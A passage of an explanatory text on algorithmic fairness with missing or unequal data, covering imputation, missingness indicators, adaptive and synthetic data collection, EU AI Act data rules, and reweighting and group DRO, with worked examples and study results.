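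Jeanselme and colleagues prove that a group's own average is a worse estimate than the overall average whenever the group's missing values are, on average, closer to the overall recorded mean than to the group's recorded mean. In the example above, the recorded means were 6 for group B and 9.77 overall. If doctors had measured mainly the members of B they expected to have low values, the missing values might average 9. With the same variance of 4, filling with B's own mean would give an error of 4 + 3² = 13, while filling with the overall mean would give 4.6. The recorded values could be the same as before, so a developer couldn't tell from them which average to use.

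The researchers used intensive care records of 36,296 adults, covering 67 laboratory tests, to test the effect on predictions. They used results from a patient's first 24 hours to predict death in the following week. Doctors had ordered more tests for patients who died (7.6 orders on average, compared with 5.7), but those patients had results for fewer of the 67 tests (37 compared with 41). The missing results therefore gave some information about whether a patient would die.

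Suppose the hospital gives extra care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. The table shows the false negative rate, which is the share of deaths that occurred among patients outside that 30%.

| Patients | Blanks filled with overall mean | Blanks filled with group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Not Black | 36.6% | 35.0% |
| Privately insured | 43.7% | 59.6% |
| Other insurance | 33.6% | 31.0% |

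Filling in missing values with group averages reversed the gap by race, from 9.5 points in favour of Black patients to 10.8 points against them. The chance that the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived was almost the same with either method (0.745 and 0.744), and it barely changed among Black patients (0.807 and 0.802). Since the model still ranked Black patients about as well among themselves, the group averages must have moved their scores down relative to the common cut-off. A developer who checked only how well the model ranked patients would have missed the reversal.

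The figures by race are imprecise. The standard deviation for Black patients is about 8 points, which implies that only about 36 Black patients in the test set died. The change from 27.1% to 45.8% amounts to roughly seven more missed patients. The evidence by insurance is stronger, because the standard deviation for privately insured patients is only about 4 points. Filling in missing values with group averages widened the gap between insurance groups from 10 to 29 points, although the group with the higher error was the one researchers usually consider advantaged.

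Multiple imputation, a more elaborate method, did not solve the problem. It predicts each missing value from the patient's other features, adds random variation and repeats the process, so that the final prediction averages over several plausible versions of the record. With it, the false negative rate for privately insured patients was 42.3%. That rate rose to 51.0% when the researchers also used insurance to predict the missing values, while the rate for other patients stayed near 35%.

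### Erasing features on purpose

Missing values can also limit how much methods can reduce gaps between groups. Wang and colleagues, who defined the fairness frontier, tested this by erasing values from the Adult and COMPAS data. They erased each feature with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% for women in Adult and for Black defendants in COMPAS, and always 10% for the other group. They then filled each blank with the feature's most common value.

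As the group's missing values increased, the frontier fell, which means that aleatoric discrimination increased. Reduction, one of the best existing algorithms for training a model under a limit on the gap, could still shrink the gap, but only by making predictions much less accurate overall. The other group had no more missing data than before, but a limit on the gap ties its error to that of the group whose missing values increased.

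Part of this loss may come from filling in the missing values rather than from erasing the original ones. The researchers calculated the frontier after imputation, when a real value of "married" was indistinguishable from a guessed one. A model that could tell them apart could rely on a person's other features when the value was a guess. The lower frontier is therefore a limit for data filled in this way, and a developer who records which values were missing may be able to do better.

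### Deleting incomplete rows

Deleting every row with a blank avoids guessing the missing values, but it removes a larger share of the group with more blanks. In the example with groups A and B, 810 members of A and 50 members of B would remain, and B's share of the training set would fall from 10% to 5.8%. The loss is much greater with many features. If each of ten features is missing independently for 10% of A and 20% of B, 35% of A's rows are complete, but only 11% of B's are.

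If the blanks within each group are completely random, deleting the rows that contain them mainly increases variance, because the remaining rows still represent that group. Otherwise, deletion also changes what kind of people remain in the data. Jeong and colleagues cite advice against deletion even when only 2 or 3% of values are missing. A hospital can drop a patient with missing values from the training data, but it still has to make predictions for new patients whose values are missing.

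### Telling the model which values are missing

Another option is to fill in the blank and add a missingness indicator, a column that is 1 where the value was missing and 0 elsewhere. Without the indicator, filling in blanks can destroy useful information. Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they drink heavily, and a doctor wants to predict who has liver disease.

| Answer | People | With liver disease |
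|---|---|---|
| No | 60 | 3 |
| Yes | 20 | 6 |
| Blank | 20 | 12 |

Predicting "healthy" for people who answered and "ill" for people who did not gives the fewest mistakes, 3 + 6 + 8 = 17. If the doctor fills the blanks with "no", 15 of the 80 people marked "no" are ill, so the best prediction for all of them is "healthy". If the doctor fills the blanks with "yes", 18 of the 40 people marked "yes" are ill, and the best prediction is again "healthy". Either way, a model trained on the filled-in answers makes at least 21 mistakes.

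Feng and colleagues prove a general version of this for models that must keep error rates similar across groups. For any loss below 33 percentage points, there are cases in which every possible imputation method lowers accuracy by at least that much. More data or a more flexible model would not recover the loss. This is a worst-case result and does not give the typical loss.

If a developer fills blanks with 0 in a linear model and adds a missing-value indicator, a feature x contributes w × x to the prediction when x is recorded, and the indicator contributes a constant b when x is missing. This is equivalent to filling each blank with b/w. With w = 2 and b = 12, for example, a missing value is treated as a 6. Training therefore sets the fill value to whatever gives the best predictions, whether or not it is close to the true value.

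But everyone still shares one such value. In the earlier example, where the outcome equals the feature plus noise, the model would learn to treat each blank as 8.57, the best single number, and the imputation error would still be 10.6 for B and 6.0 for A. If each group had its own indicator, the model would learn the group averages instead. Because it would learn them from outcomes, they would also be right when the blanks are not random, if the same pattern continues after training.

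In the intensive care study, when missing values were filled in with the overall mean, adding indicators reduced the false negative rate from 27.1% to 22.4% for Black patients and from 36.6% to 29.9% for others. Indicators did not undo the harm from filling in group averages, and the rate for Black patients stayed at about 46%. Indicators can also widen a gap while helping both groups. With multiple imputation, they raised the chance of ranking patients correctly from 0.722 to 0.767 for publicly insured patients and from 0.762 to 0.819 for privately insured ones, so the gap grew from 0.040 to 0.052.

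### Changing the weights as well

An indicator, like the flag in the basketball example, does not change the weights of the other features, even though a feature may need more weight when another is missing. Feng and colleagues let the weights change by adding columns that multiply each feature by the indicators for the others. But 11 features that can each be missing require 110 such columns, and a group with few examples may not have enough data to estimate their weights.

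They also propose sorting people by which features they lack and training a separate model for each cluster. Each cluster must have a minimum size and a reasonable share of each group. For nonlinear models, they resample the training data with replacement to make many new training sets, each with the original number of people in every combination of group and outcome. They add indicators for missing values, fill in the values separately in each set, and train a model on it with an existing method for reducing gaps. The final prediction averages the models' scores.

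The researchers tested the linear versions on census and COMPAS data after erasing values in different ways. When values were missing completely at random or at random, indicators and the extra products did about as well as plain imputation. When values were missing not at random, both were clearly more accurate than plain imputation for the same gap. On the high school survey, where the missing values were real, the results depended on the method for reducing gaps. With one method, indicators helped only slightly, and the extra products raised accuracy but widened the gap. With another, all the adaptations did better than plain imputation. Clustering was hard to assess on the census and COMPAS data because most runs found only one cluster.

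Including an indicator for missing values in a model gives people a reason to hide unfavourable information. If a lender's model treats a missing income as slightly below average, applicants with very low incomes do better by leaving it out. As more of them do so, the old weight on the indicator becomes wrong, and the indicator may penalise applicants who left the field blank for other reasons.

### Trees that treat a blank as a value

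Decision trees can use incomplete records without imputation. At each branch, a tree might send patients with a blood pressure of 140 or less to the left and the rest to the right. Under a method called missing incorporated in attributes, the tree sends patients with no recorded blood pressure to whichever side gives better predictions, or separates them from everyone else. XGBoost software handles missing values this way. Different branches can treat the same missing value differently, so the tree, unlike a linear model, doesn't depend on a single fill value.

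Jeong and colleagues combined this idea with a limit on the gap. Their algorithm searches for the tree that minimises

error rate + λ × gap,

where a larger λ gives more weight to equality. An exact search is slow, so they stopped after 60 seconds per tree and let 30 trees vote. On COMPAS, the result was more accurate than the existing methods at the same gap in false negative rates. On Adult, it roughly tied with Reduction after mean imputation. On the high school survey, it was more accurate when they allowed a larger gap, but Reduction achieved a smaller one, of about one percentage point.

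The COMPAS and Adult results call for some caution, because the researchers erased the values themselves and chose rates that produced a gap in an ordinary model. For example, they removed the number of earlier offences for 40% of Black defendants and 10% of white defendants. Caton, Malisetty and Haas explain in *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning* that the standard data sets in fairness research do not reflect the missing values found in practice, which is why such experiments are common. The high school survey is the more realistic test, and the trees had no clear advantage there at small gaps.

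### Which choices hold up

No method works best in every case. In simulations by Jeanselme and colleagues, a group of 1,000 patients had the same rate of illness as a majority of 100,000, but the illness affected a different feature in each group. Only the feature affected in the small group had missing values. The table shows the chance that the model ranked an ill member of the small group above a healthy one.

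| What the blanks depended on | Overall mean | Group mean | Multiple imputation | Overall mean and indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | 0.679 | 0.872 | 0.651 | 0.725 |
| The other, recorded feature | 0.785 | 0.753 | 0.815 | 0.835 |
| The missing value itself | 0.641 | 0.650 | 0.652 | 0.773 |

Group averages were by far the best choice when blanks depended only on group membership, and the worst in the next row. The score across the whole population was at least 0.967 in every case, so the usual overall evaluation would have shown almost none of these differences. Adding an indicator to the overall mean helped in all three cases. But when blanks depended only on group membership, adding one to a version of multiple imputation that used group membership lowered the small group's score from 0.795 to 0.694.

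Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) also found no single best imputation method in a much larger comparison, *Still More Shades of Null*. They ran 29,736 combinations of data, imputation method and model, including data with several patterns of missingness at once and data in which the pattern changed between training and use. Accuracy, equality between groups and the stability of predictions often traded off against each other, and the balance depended on the type of missingness and the model as well as the imputation method.

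The pattern of missing values is likely to change in a hospital. If a model's predictions prompt doctors to order more tests, fewer values will be missing, and a blank will no longer mean what it did in the training data. Missing-value indicators are then the riskiest choice, because the model has learned to treat doctors' old testing habits as evidence about patients. Indicators are a sensible default if the pattern is likely to stay the same.

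In either case, a developer should try several methods on test cases that include incomplete records and compare each group's errors at the cut-off the hospital will use. Jeanselme and colleagues also recommend reporting how much the gap varies between methods. If the gap changes direction, as it did for Black patients in intensive care, the data do not establish which group the model disadvantages.

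For a person with many missing values, the prediction may depend more on the imputation method than on anything known about them. Feng and colleagues ask whether a model should make any prediction in such cases. Withholding predictions would mostly affect the group with more missing values. Someone would then need to collect the missing information or make the decision another way.

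## Getting more data for the group that lacks it

Developers can try to fill a gap in the data by recording more people from the group or recording more about each person. If they can do neither, they sometimes generate artificial examples. Each approach has drawbacks, and some of them affect the group's members rather than the developers.

### Planning a collection from a pilot sample

Before paying for thousands of new records, a developer can collect a small pilot sample from every group, train models on subsets of different sizes and fit a learning curve to each group's errors. The developer can then use the curves to forecast each group's error for any mix of new examples, and choose the mix that minimizes the highest error forecast for any group.

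Rolf and colleagues tested this on reviews of history and fantasy books, using a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre. They then drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews using the mix that the curves recommended, each genre's share of the population, or an even split. Over ten trials, each with a new pilot sample, the recommended mix had the lowest average worst-group error at every size and did not raise overall error.

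But the recommendations varied a lot between trials. For a new set of 5,000 reviews, one genre's recommended share ranged from 0.02% to 4%. For 40,000 reviews, it ranged from 0.002% to 82% (about one review to nearly 33,000).

An invented example shows why the recommendations can become less stable as the planned collection grows. In this example, a pilot study suggests that the squared error in predicting length of stay is a floor plus 100/n for group A and a floor plus 400/n for group B, where n is the number of examples from that group. The table gives the share of examples from A that minimises the worst-group error.

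| Estimated floors | A's share of 1,000 examples | A's share of 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 20% |
| B's floor higher by 1 | 7% | 1% |
| A's floor higher by 1 | 65% | 96% |

If the error floors are equal, A always needs a quarter as many examples as B. If one group's floor is higher, that group's error can never fall as low as the other's floor, so its recommended share keeps growing with the total. The recommendation for a large collection therefore depends mainly on which floor the pilot study estimates to be higher, and that estimate may be wrong if the sample is small.

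A share near zero is also unreliable because the learning curve applies only above a minimum number of examples from each group. Rolf and colleagues advise treating the recommended mix as one signal among many, especially if the new sample will be much larger than the pilot. A cautious developer could collect the data in several rounds and refit the curves after each round.

### Sampling from the worst-served group

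Adaptive sampling doesn't need a learning curve. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, start with a rough model and repeat three steps:

1. Measure the model's loss in each group on a fixed comparison set.
2. Draw a new labelled example from the group with the highest loss.
3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its loss on that example.

If the loss is 0.62 in group B and 0.50 in group A, the next examples come from B until its loss drops below A's. The final model uses the average of the weights from all the rounds. For models such as linear and logistic regression, the researchers prove that after T rounds

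expected worst-group error ≤ lowest achievable worst-group error + WL/√T + 2R,

where W is the furthest the weights can move from their starting values, L is the steepest slope of the loss, and R is a limit on the error in measuring a group's loss. Four times as many rounds halve the term WL/√T. But R depends on the group with the fewest comparison cases, and further rounds do not reduce it. A developer therefore needs enough data from the small group to measure its error, as well as new examples for training.

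The researchers tested the method by drawing from existing records instead of collecting new ones. On two small data sets, covering drug use by 1,885 people and crime in 1,994 communities, the worst-served group's error fell, but the other groups' errors typically rose. Both tests used the same records for training and evaluation. A larger test used 101,766 hospital records on diabetes to predict readmission, with a third of them held out for evaluation. The method reduced error for the two oldest age groups compared with ordinary training. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2021) proposes a rival sampling rule and reports that the two methods perform about equally well after enough tuning.

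If a group's error is high because of noise, adaptive sampling can waste money by continuing to draw from that group after more examples stop helping. Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing some examples from the whole population instead. For example, if a coin toss determines whether each new example comes from the whole population or the worst-served group, about half will come from the whole population.

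### Surveillance, consent and wrong labels

Sampling one group more heavily means collecting more information about its members. Rolf and colleagues warn that this can subject them to undue surveillance or bypass their consent. Some people also have good reasons to stay out of the records. For example, being added to the data might leave immigrants who fear deportation worse off, even if a model then made better predictions about them.

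More examples also cannot correct labels that are systematically wrong. In the earlier hospital example, more records could not reveal the cases that doctors had missed. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes accurate labels, and that this assumption can fail for arrests, past hiring decisions and skin cancer diagnoses. When it does, the money would be better spent on measuring the outcome properly, for instance by surveying people about offences instead of counting arrests.

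### Asking more questions about some people

A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can order another test. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to automated decisions in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. Their system first predicts a probability from a few features and stops if that probability is above an upper limit or below a lower one. Otherwise it collects another feature and predicts again, until the probability passes a limit, further features stop helping or no features remain.

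For example, an agency might stop asking questions once a household's estimated probability of being poor is below 20% or above 80%. A household that starts at 12% needs no more questions. For another that starts at 45%, the number of rooms might raise the estimate to 60%, and the lack of a refrigerator might then raise it to 84%, so the agency can stop there. Each question can come from a fixed ranking of features, or it can be the one predicted to change that household's estimate most.

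The model has to work with whatever features the agency has collected, so the researchers used a random forest. When a tree splits on a missing feature, the forest follows both branches and takes a weighted average of the results. The researchers also tried a simpler version with a fixed number of features for each group, such as 10 for urban households and 20 for rural ones.

They tested these methods on a Mexican survey of 70,305 households and on three smaller data sets about income, credit and heart disease. They compared them with an existing method that equalises error rates by randomising some predictions for the better-served group. On the Mexican and income data, fixed group budgets gave both groups lower false positive and false negative rates than randomisation did, for the same average number of features. For equalising both error rates, deciding how many features to collect for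 each person tended to work best. On the income data, no number of features could equalise both rates between white and non-white people.

In these tests, the researchers already had every feature and only simulated collecting them. Their method needs complete records for training, so it cannot help with a feature that nobody has recorded for the group. It also treats every feature as equally expensive, although counting rooms costs far less than a blood test. Under a fixed budget, asking fewer questions about the group that is easier to predict frees money for the other group. Without a budget limit, asking fewer questions would only make the first group's predictions worse.

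### Screening people near the cut-off

A lender may care less about equal error rates than about finding people who would benefit from a loan. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 13 applicants and a budget of $2,000. Each loan costs $400, and screening an applicant's circumstances costs $50. Five applicants have long credit histories and an expected benefit of $750 each from a loan. The other eight have no credit history and an expected benefit of $500 each. Screening would show that about half of those eight would benefit by $1,000 and the rest would not benefit.

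| Strategy | Spent on screening | Loans | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen nobody | $0 | 5, all to people with credit histories | $3,750 |
| Screen all eight without histories | $400 | 4 on average, all to people without histories | $4,000 |

Finding one good applicant takes two screenings on average, so the loan costs $500 including screening and returns $2.00 of benefit per dollar, compared with $1.88 for a loan to someone with a credit history. If screening cost more than about $67 per person, the lender would do better without it. The better strategy leaves all five applicants with credit histories without a loan.

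In larger problems, the lender tries many cut-offs for approval. For each one, a computer works out whom to screen to get the highest expected benefit within the budget, and the lender keeps the best combination of cut-off and people to screen. This favours screening people near the cut-off, who are not always those about whom the model is least sure. The model is least sure about an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying. But if the lender approves anyone above 30%, and screening could move the estimate only to 45% or 55%, screening that applicant would not change the decision.

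Cai and colleagues also tested the method on German credit data about 1,000 people. They assumed that the lender initially knew only that 60% of people who did not own their homes were creditworthy, but could learn more about each of them for $100. The lender had $150,000 for screening and loans of $1,000 each. A repaid loan brought a benefit of $1,000, and a default caused $200 of harm.

The lender also had to provide at least $50,000 of benefit to people who did not own their homes. Without screening, a loan to one of them has an expected benefit of 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 200 = $520, so meeting the requirement takes about 96 loans. With screening, the lender can choose better borrowers and needs fewer loans. Screening raised the highest possible benefit for all borrowers from $102,000 to $119,000, or 17%.

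That gain may be overstated, because the researchers fitted a model to all 1,000 people and used its estimates as the screening results. A real lender would also have to find out how informative screening is, perhaps by trying it on a random sample of applicants.

Screening puts an extra burden on people who lack records. Someone with a long credit history may get an immediate decision, while someone without one has to hand over phone and electricity bills. A person who needs the loan can hardly refuse. Noriega-Campero and colleagues acknowledge that people can lose privacy, money and opportunities because of the questions, but they leave these losses out of their calculations.

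### How developers make synthetic examples

Synthetic data avoids asking anyone for more information. One of the simplest methods, SMOTE, dates from 2002. It takes a real example of a kind that is rare in the data, finds a similar one, and creates a new example at a random point between them:

new example = x + r × (neighbour − x),

where r is between 0 and 1. Given a patient aged 60 with a blood pressure of 140 and another aged 70 with a blood pressure of 160, an r of 0.3 gives a synthetic patient aged 63 with a blood pressure of 146.

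Newer methods train a neural network to imitate real data. A diffusion model, for instance, learns to remove noise added to real images. It can then turn pure noise into a new image. If the training images have labels, developers can ask for a particular combination of them, such as a chest X-ray of a woman with fluid in her lungs.

*MedEqualizer* (2025) does something similar for tables of patient records. It generates extra records for any demographic combination with fewer than 150 real patients, and keeps only those that pass two checks for how closely they resemble real ones. The checks can remove implausible patients but can't add kinds of patient missing from the real records.

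A generator that learns only from a group's few records adds no information about the group. Suppose a hospital has records of 50 patients from group B, and their lengths of stay have a variance of 4. The average stay of these patients estimates B's true average with an expected squared error of 4/50 = 0.08. Synthetic patients based on those 50 will have stays that cluster around the same estimate, so they reproduce its error. The average stay of 1,000 synthetic patients has an expected squared error of 0.08 + 4/1,000 = 0.084, which is slightly worse.

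A generator can do better by learning from a larger group, but only if what is true of that group is also nearly true of the smaller one. If it learns from thousands of patients in group A, and A's true average is within 0.1 days of B's, the error is at most about 0.1² + 0.004 = 0.014. If the averages differ by half a day, the error is about 0.25, three times as large as with the 50 real patients alone.

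### When synthetic examples help

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used diffusion models to add synthetic images to three kinds of medical data. With chest X-rays, this reduced the gap between men and women by 45% on images from a different collection, and improved average performance by 5%. With photographs of skin conditions, they limited the under-represented sex to 100 training images. The synthetic images then raised the share of high-risk conditions that the model detected, in relative terms, by 27% on similar images and by 64% on images from Australia.

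With tissue slides, the best method combined synthetic images with random colour changes. It improved accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital by 48.5% over a model that used neither. But it was only 3.2% better than a model that used the colour changes alone, so most of the improvement did not require synthetic images.

The generators were also trained on more real images than the diagnostic models were, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra real data. The additional images were 1.8 million tissue-slide images without diagnoses, unlabelled images of skin conditions from Australia and Colombia, and X-rays with uncertain labels. Ktena and colleagues recommend synthetic images only as a complement to collecting more real data.

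More recent tests have had mixed results. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) trained a model on synthetic chest X-rays and then on real ones. On one data set, this improved performance in seven of eight groups defined by sex and race or ethnicity. But the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.149 with and without the synthetic images. For groups defined by sex and age, the model with synthetic training had the smallest gap on three of four data sets.

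Another test suggests that synthetic images can do harm when real ones are scarce. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) describes adding 40,000 synthetic image slices, balanced by sex and age, to different numbers of real ones. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

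| Training data | Average over ten groups | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, unbalanced | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Real images, balanced | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic images | 0.85 | 0.31 |

When the researchers added the same 40,000 synthetic images to only 500 real ones, performance got worse. Real images then made up about 1% of the training set, so any systematic flaw in the synthetic images dominated. Ktena and colleagues had found the opposite with tissue slides, where synthetic images helped most when two of the three hospitals had few labelled examples. They had trained their generator on 1.8 million unlabelled images, which may explain the difference.

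In *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, Kumar and Rose (2026) tested synthetic data for tables of patient records, both in simulations and in predicting which heart failure patients would die in hospital. They compared it with repeating real records from small groups or giving those records more weight. The effect on gaps between groups depended on the prediction algorithm and on how closely the patients resembled those in the training data. Kumar and Rose warn that a generator can learn and reproduce accidental patterns in a small group's records.

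Even with a good generator, a developer must decide how many synthetic examples to create. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) points out that adding them changes how much each group influences the model, and that the mix that best reduces a gap need not be exactly balanced. A developer should try several mixes, try simply repeating the real records, and test each resulting model on real cases from the group. If synthetic examples do no better than repetition, the generator has probably added nothing useful.

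Synthetic records do not remove privacy concerns either. A generator can memorise a rare patient's record and produce a near copy, and the risk is greatest for the small groups the method is meant to help. Ktena and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, and add that realistic images may give users too much confidence in a system.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates the data used to develop systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and university admissions. Under Article 10, the provider (usually the developer) must assess whether it has enough suitable data and examine that data for biases that could lead to discrimination. It must also identify any gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance with the Act and decide how to address them.

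Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the groups the system will be used on. Article 10 does not set a minimum number of examples for each group, require equal error rates or prescribe any of the methods above.

Finding a gap between ethnic groups usually requires data on ethnicity, which European law protects along with data on health and sexual orientation. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the AI Act's rules on using such data to detect and correct bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use the data for this purpose only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must restrict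 access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not require any of them to look for bias. The deletion rule protects the people concerned, but it could make it harder to check later whether a gap has returned.

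The amendment also postponed the duties in Article 10. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, they will apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that providers could follow to comply. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

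## Training on unequal data: reweighting, worst-group training and separate models

When nobody can collect more data because the study is over or the money has run out, the developer can still change how a model learns from the existing records. Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all training examples. A group with 5% of the examples has only 5% of the weight in that average, so a model can perform badly on the group and still have a low average loss.

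### Changing what training minimises

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each example by

weight = γ/α,

where γ is the group's share of the population and α is its allocation, its share of the training set. If group B is 20% of the population but 5% of the training set, each of its examples gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each example from group A gets 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. The weighted average then estimates the average loss in the population. If the training set already matches the population, every weight is 1 and the method does nothing for a small group. Developers who want to help such a group often give all groups the same total weight instead.

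Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) ignores population shares. It looks for the model that minimises the worst-group error,

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ loss,

where the sum runs over the n_g training examples from group g. The usual algorithm gives each group a weight and keeps raising the weights of the groups with the highest current loss. Both methods need group labels for training, but the finished model does not have to know anyone's group.

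Suppose a developer has to choose between three models for groups A and B.

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Average, training set (95% A) | Average, population (80% A) | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 40% | 11.5% | 16.0% | 40% |
| Second | 12% | 24% | 12.6% | 14.4% | 24% |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20% |

Ordinary training selects the first model, importance weighting selects the second, and group DRO selects the third. For every 1,000 people in the population, switching from the second model to the third prevents 8 mistakes in group B but causes 64 in group A.

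Group DRO can also lose a lot of accuracy in one group because of noise in the other. In the earlier hospital example, patients in B stay four days longer than otherwise similar patients in A, and the model must use a single intercept. If both groups have the same noise variance, group DRO puts the intercept halfway between them, which adds 4 to each group's squared error. If B's noise variance is 8 higher, group DRO moves the intercept a day closer to B. The avoidable part of the error then falls from 4 to 1 in B and rises from 4 to 9 in A. If B's noise variance is at least 16 higher, group DRO fits the intercept to B alone.

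### Weights add no information

A weight of 4 makes one patient count as four, but the hospital still knows about only one patient. If that patient's stay was unusual, the weight magnifies the coincidence. When losses vary equally within both groups, a weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted one based on

(Σ weight)²/Σ weight²

examples. With 950 examples from A and 50 from B, the weights of 0.84 and 4 reduce 1,000 examples to the equivalent of about 680. Giving both groups the same total weight requires weights of 0.53 and 10, and the equivalent number falls to 190.

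Five hundred examples from each of the two groups, all with a weight of 1, would give the groups equal influence and keep the full precision of 1,000 examples. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that the most precise weights are inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the loss in each group. If a group's weight is higher than that, the developer could get the same objective with less variance by using more examples from the group and giving each a smaller weight.

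Reweighting can also stop having any effect in very flexible models. If a neural network fits every training example perfectly, all the losses are zero and no choice of weights changes the total loss. The network may have memorised the small group's examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. Stopping training early or penalising complicated models can prevent this.

The experiments by Rolf and colleagues fit this account. Reweighting and group DRO both helped most when a group's share was very small. On the photographs and skin lesions, group DRO reduced the groups' errors more than importance weighting did. It even lowered the average error when older patients supplied fewer than 20% of the skin images. Importance weighting had little effect on random forests for online courses and incomes, and it increased the error of a logistic regression on book reviews. Rolf and colleagues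 did not try group DRO on those three data sets because its algorithm does not easily fit the models they used.

### Tests against ordinary training

Simple balancing can do nearly as well as group DRO. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods on two image and two language tasks, with groups defined by combining the outcome with another attribute. In one task, a network had to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. A network could therefore do well on average by treating a man's face as a sign of darker hair.

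Subsampling, one of the balancing methods, discards examples at random from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. The table gives accuracy for the worst-served group, averaged over the tasks. The last column excludes MultiNLI, a task that involves judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another.

| Training method | All four tasks | Without MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
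| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| Reweighting the groups | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Subsampling | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 81.3% |

Group DRO's lead over the balancing methods came entirely from MultiNLI. On the blond-hair task, subsampling kept only 5,548 images, about 3% of the total, and raised worst-group accuracy from 79.7% to 85.6%. Discarding so much data helped because the main problem was that the network used sex as a misleading shortcut for predicting hair color. Once it could no longer do so, the 1,387 blond men were enough to learn from. For a group with 50 examples and no such shortcut, discarding other people's records could make predictions worse.

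Group labels helped most in choosing between trained models. When the validation set (the examples developers use to compare versions of a model) lacked these labels, worst-group accuracy fell by at least 10 points for every method, including ordinary training.

Tests on medical images were less encouraging. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ordinary training with ten alternatives, including resampling, group DRO and separate classifiers on top of a shared network, by training more than 7,000 models on ten collections of X-rays, scans and photographs. None of the alternatives was significantly better than ordinary training, either on images from the same source as the training data or on images from elsewhere. Some of the collections were very small (one had 110 brain scans), so modest improvements could have gone undetected.

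The rule for choosing the final model mattered more. One rule combines each group's best score from any model into an ideal point, then picks the model closest to that point. In the table above, the ideal point is an error of 10% in A and 20% in B, and the second model is the closest. A developer can use this rule to choose among models produced by ordinary training.

In a newer comparison, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tuned ordinary training as carefully as its rivals. They used over 10,000 hours of processor time on seven image data sets. The table gives the score of the worst-served group. The score is accuracy in per cent, except for the two skin tasks, where it is the chance of ranking a malignant case above a benign one.

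| Task (groups) | Ordinary | Resampling | Group DRO | Separate classifiers | Random image changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy hair (sex) | 83.8 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| Sex (race) | 91.8 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 92.2 |
| Ethnicity (sex) | 66.3 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 67.7 |
| Visible face (sex) | 64.3 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 62.6 | 64.9 |
| Skin cancer (age) | 84.7 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
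| Skin cancer (skin type) | 88.4 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 88.5 | 90.2 |
| Bird species | 84.2 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 64.5 | 84.5 |

Most of the differences are under one point. Group DRO beat ordinary training on two of the seven tasks, and resampling did so on three. The most reliable method was RandAugment, which alters training images at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, and does not use group information. Unlike reweighting, it adds outside knowledge, namely that a rotated picture of a tumour still shows a tumour.

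Tan and colleagues recommend such changes to improve both accuracy and equality, but their results support the claim about accuracy better. Across seven tasks, the worst-served group's score improved on six and was unchanged on one. The gap between the groups narrowed on only two tasks and widened slightly on the other five, because the better-served group often gained more.

### Weighting by the cause of a gap

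*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) showed that rebalancing data by sex, a natural response to a gap between men and women, can be useless or harmful when something else causes the gap. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They chose training images in which patients with pacemakers usually had fluid and those without usually had healthy lungs. This pattern held in 95% of images for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test images, pacemakers and fluid were unrelated.

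The ordinary network learned to rely on pacemakers. It was 90% accurate on images like those in the training set, with a 12-point gap between the sexes, but only 66% accurate on the test images. Rebalancing by sex could not help because there were already equal numbers of men and women. Even if a network had been trained only on the sex with the weaker pattern, the shortcut would have been right for 80% of its training images. The remedy was to give more weight to the rare combinations, such as patients with fluid and no pacemaker.

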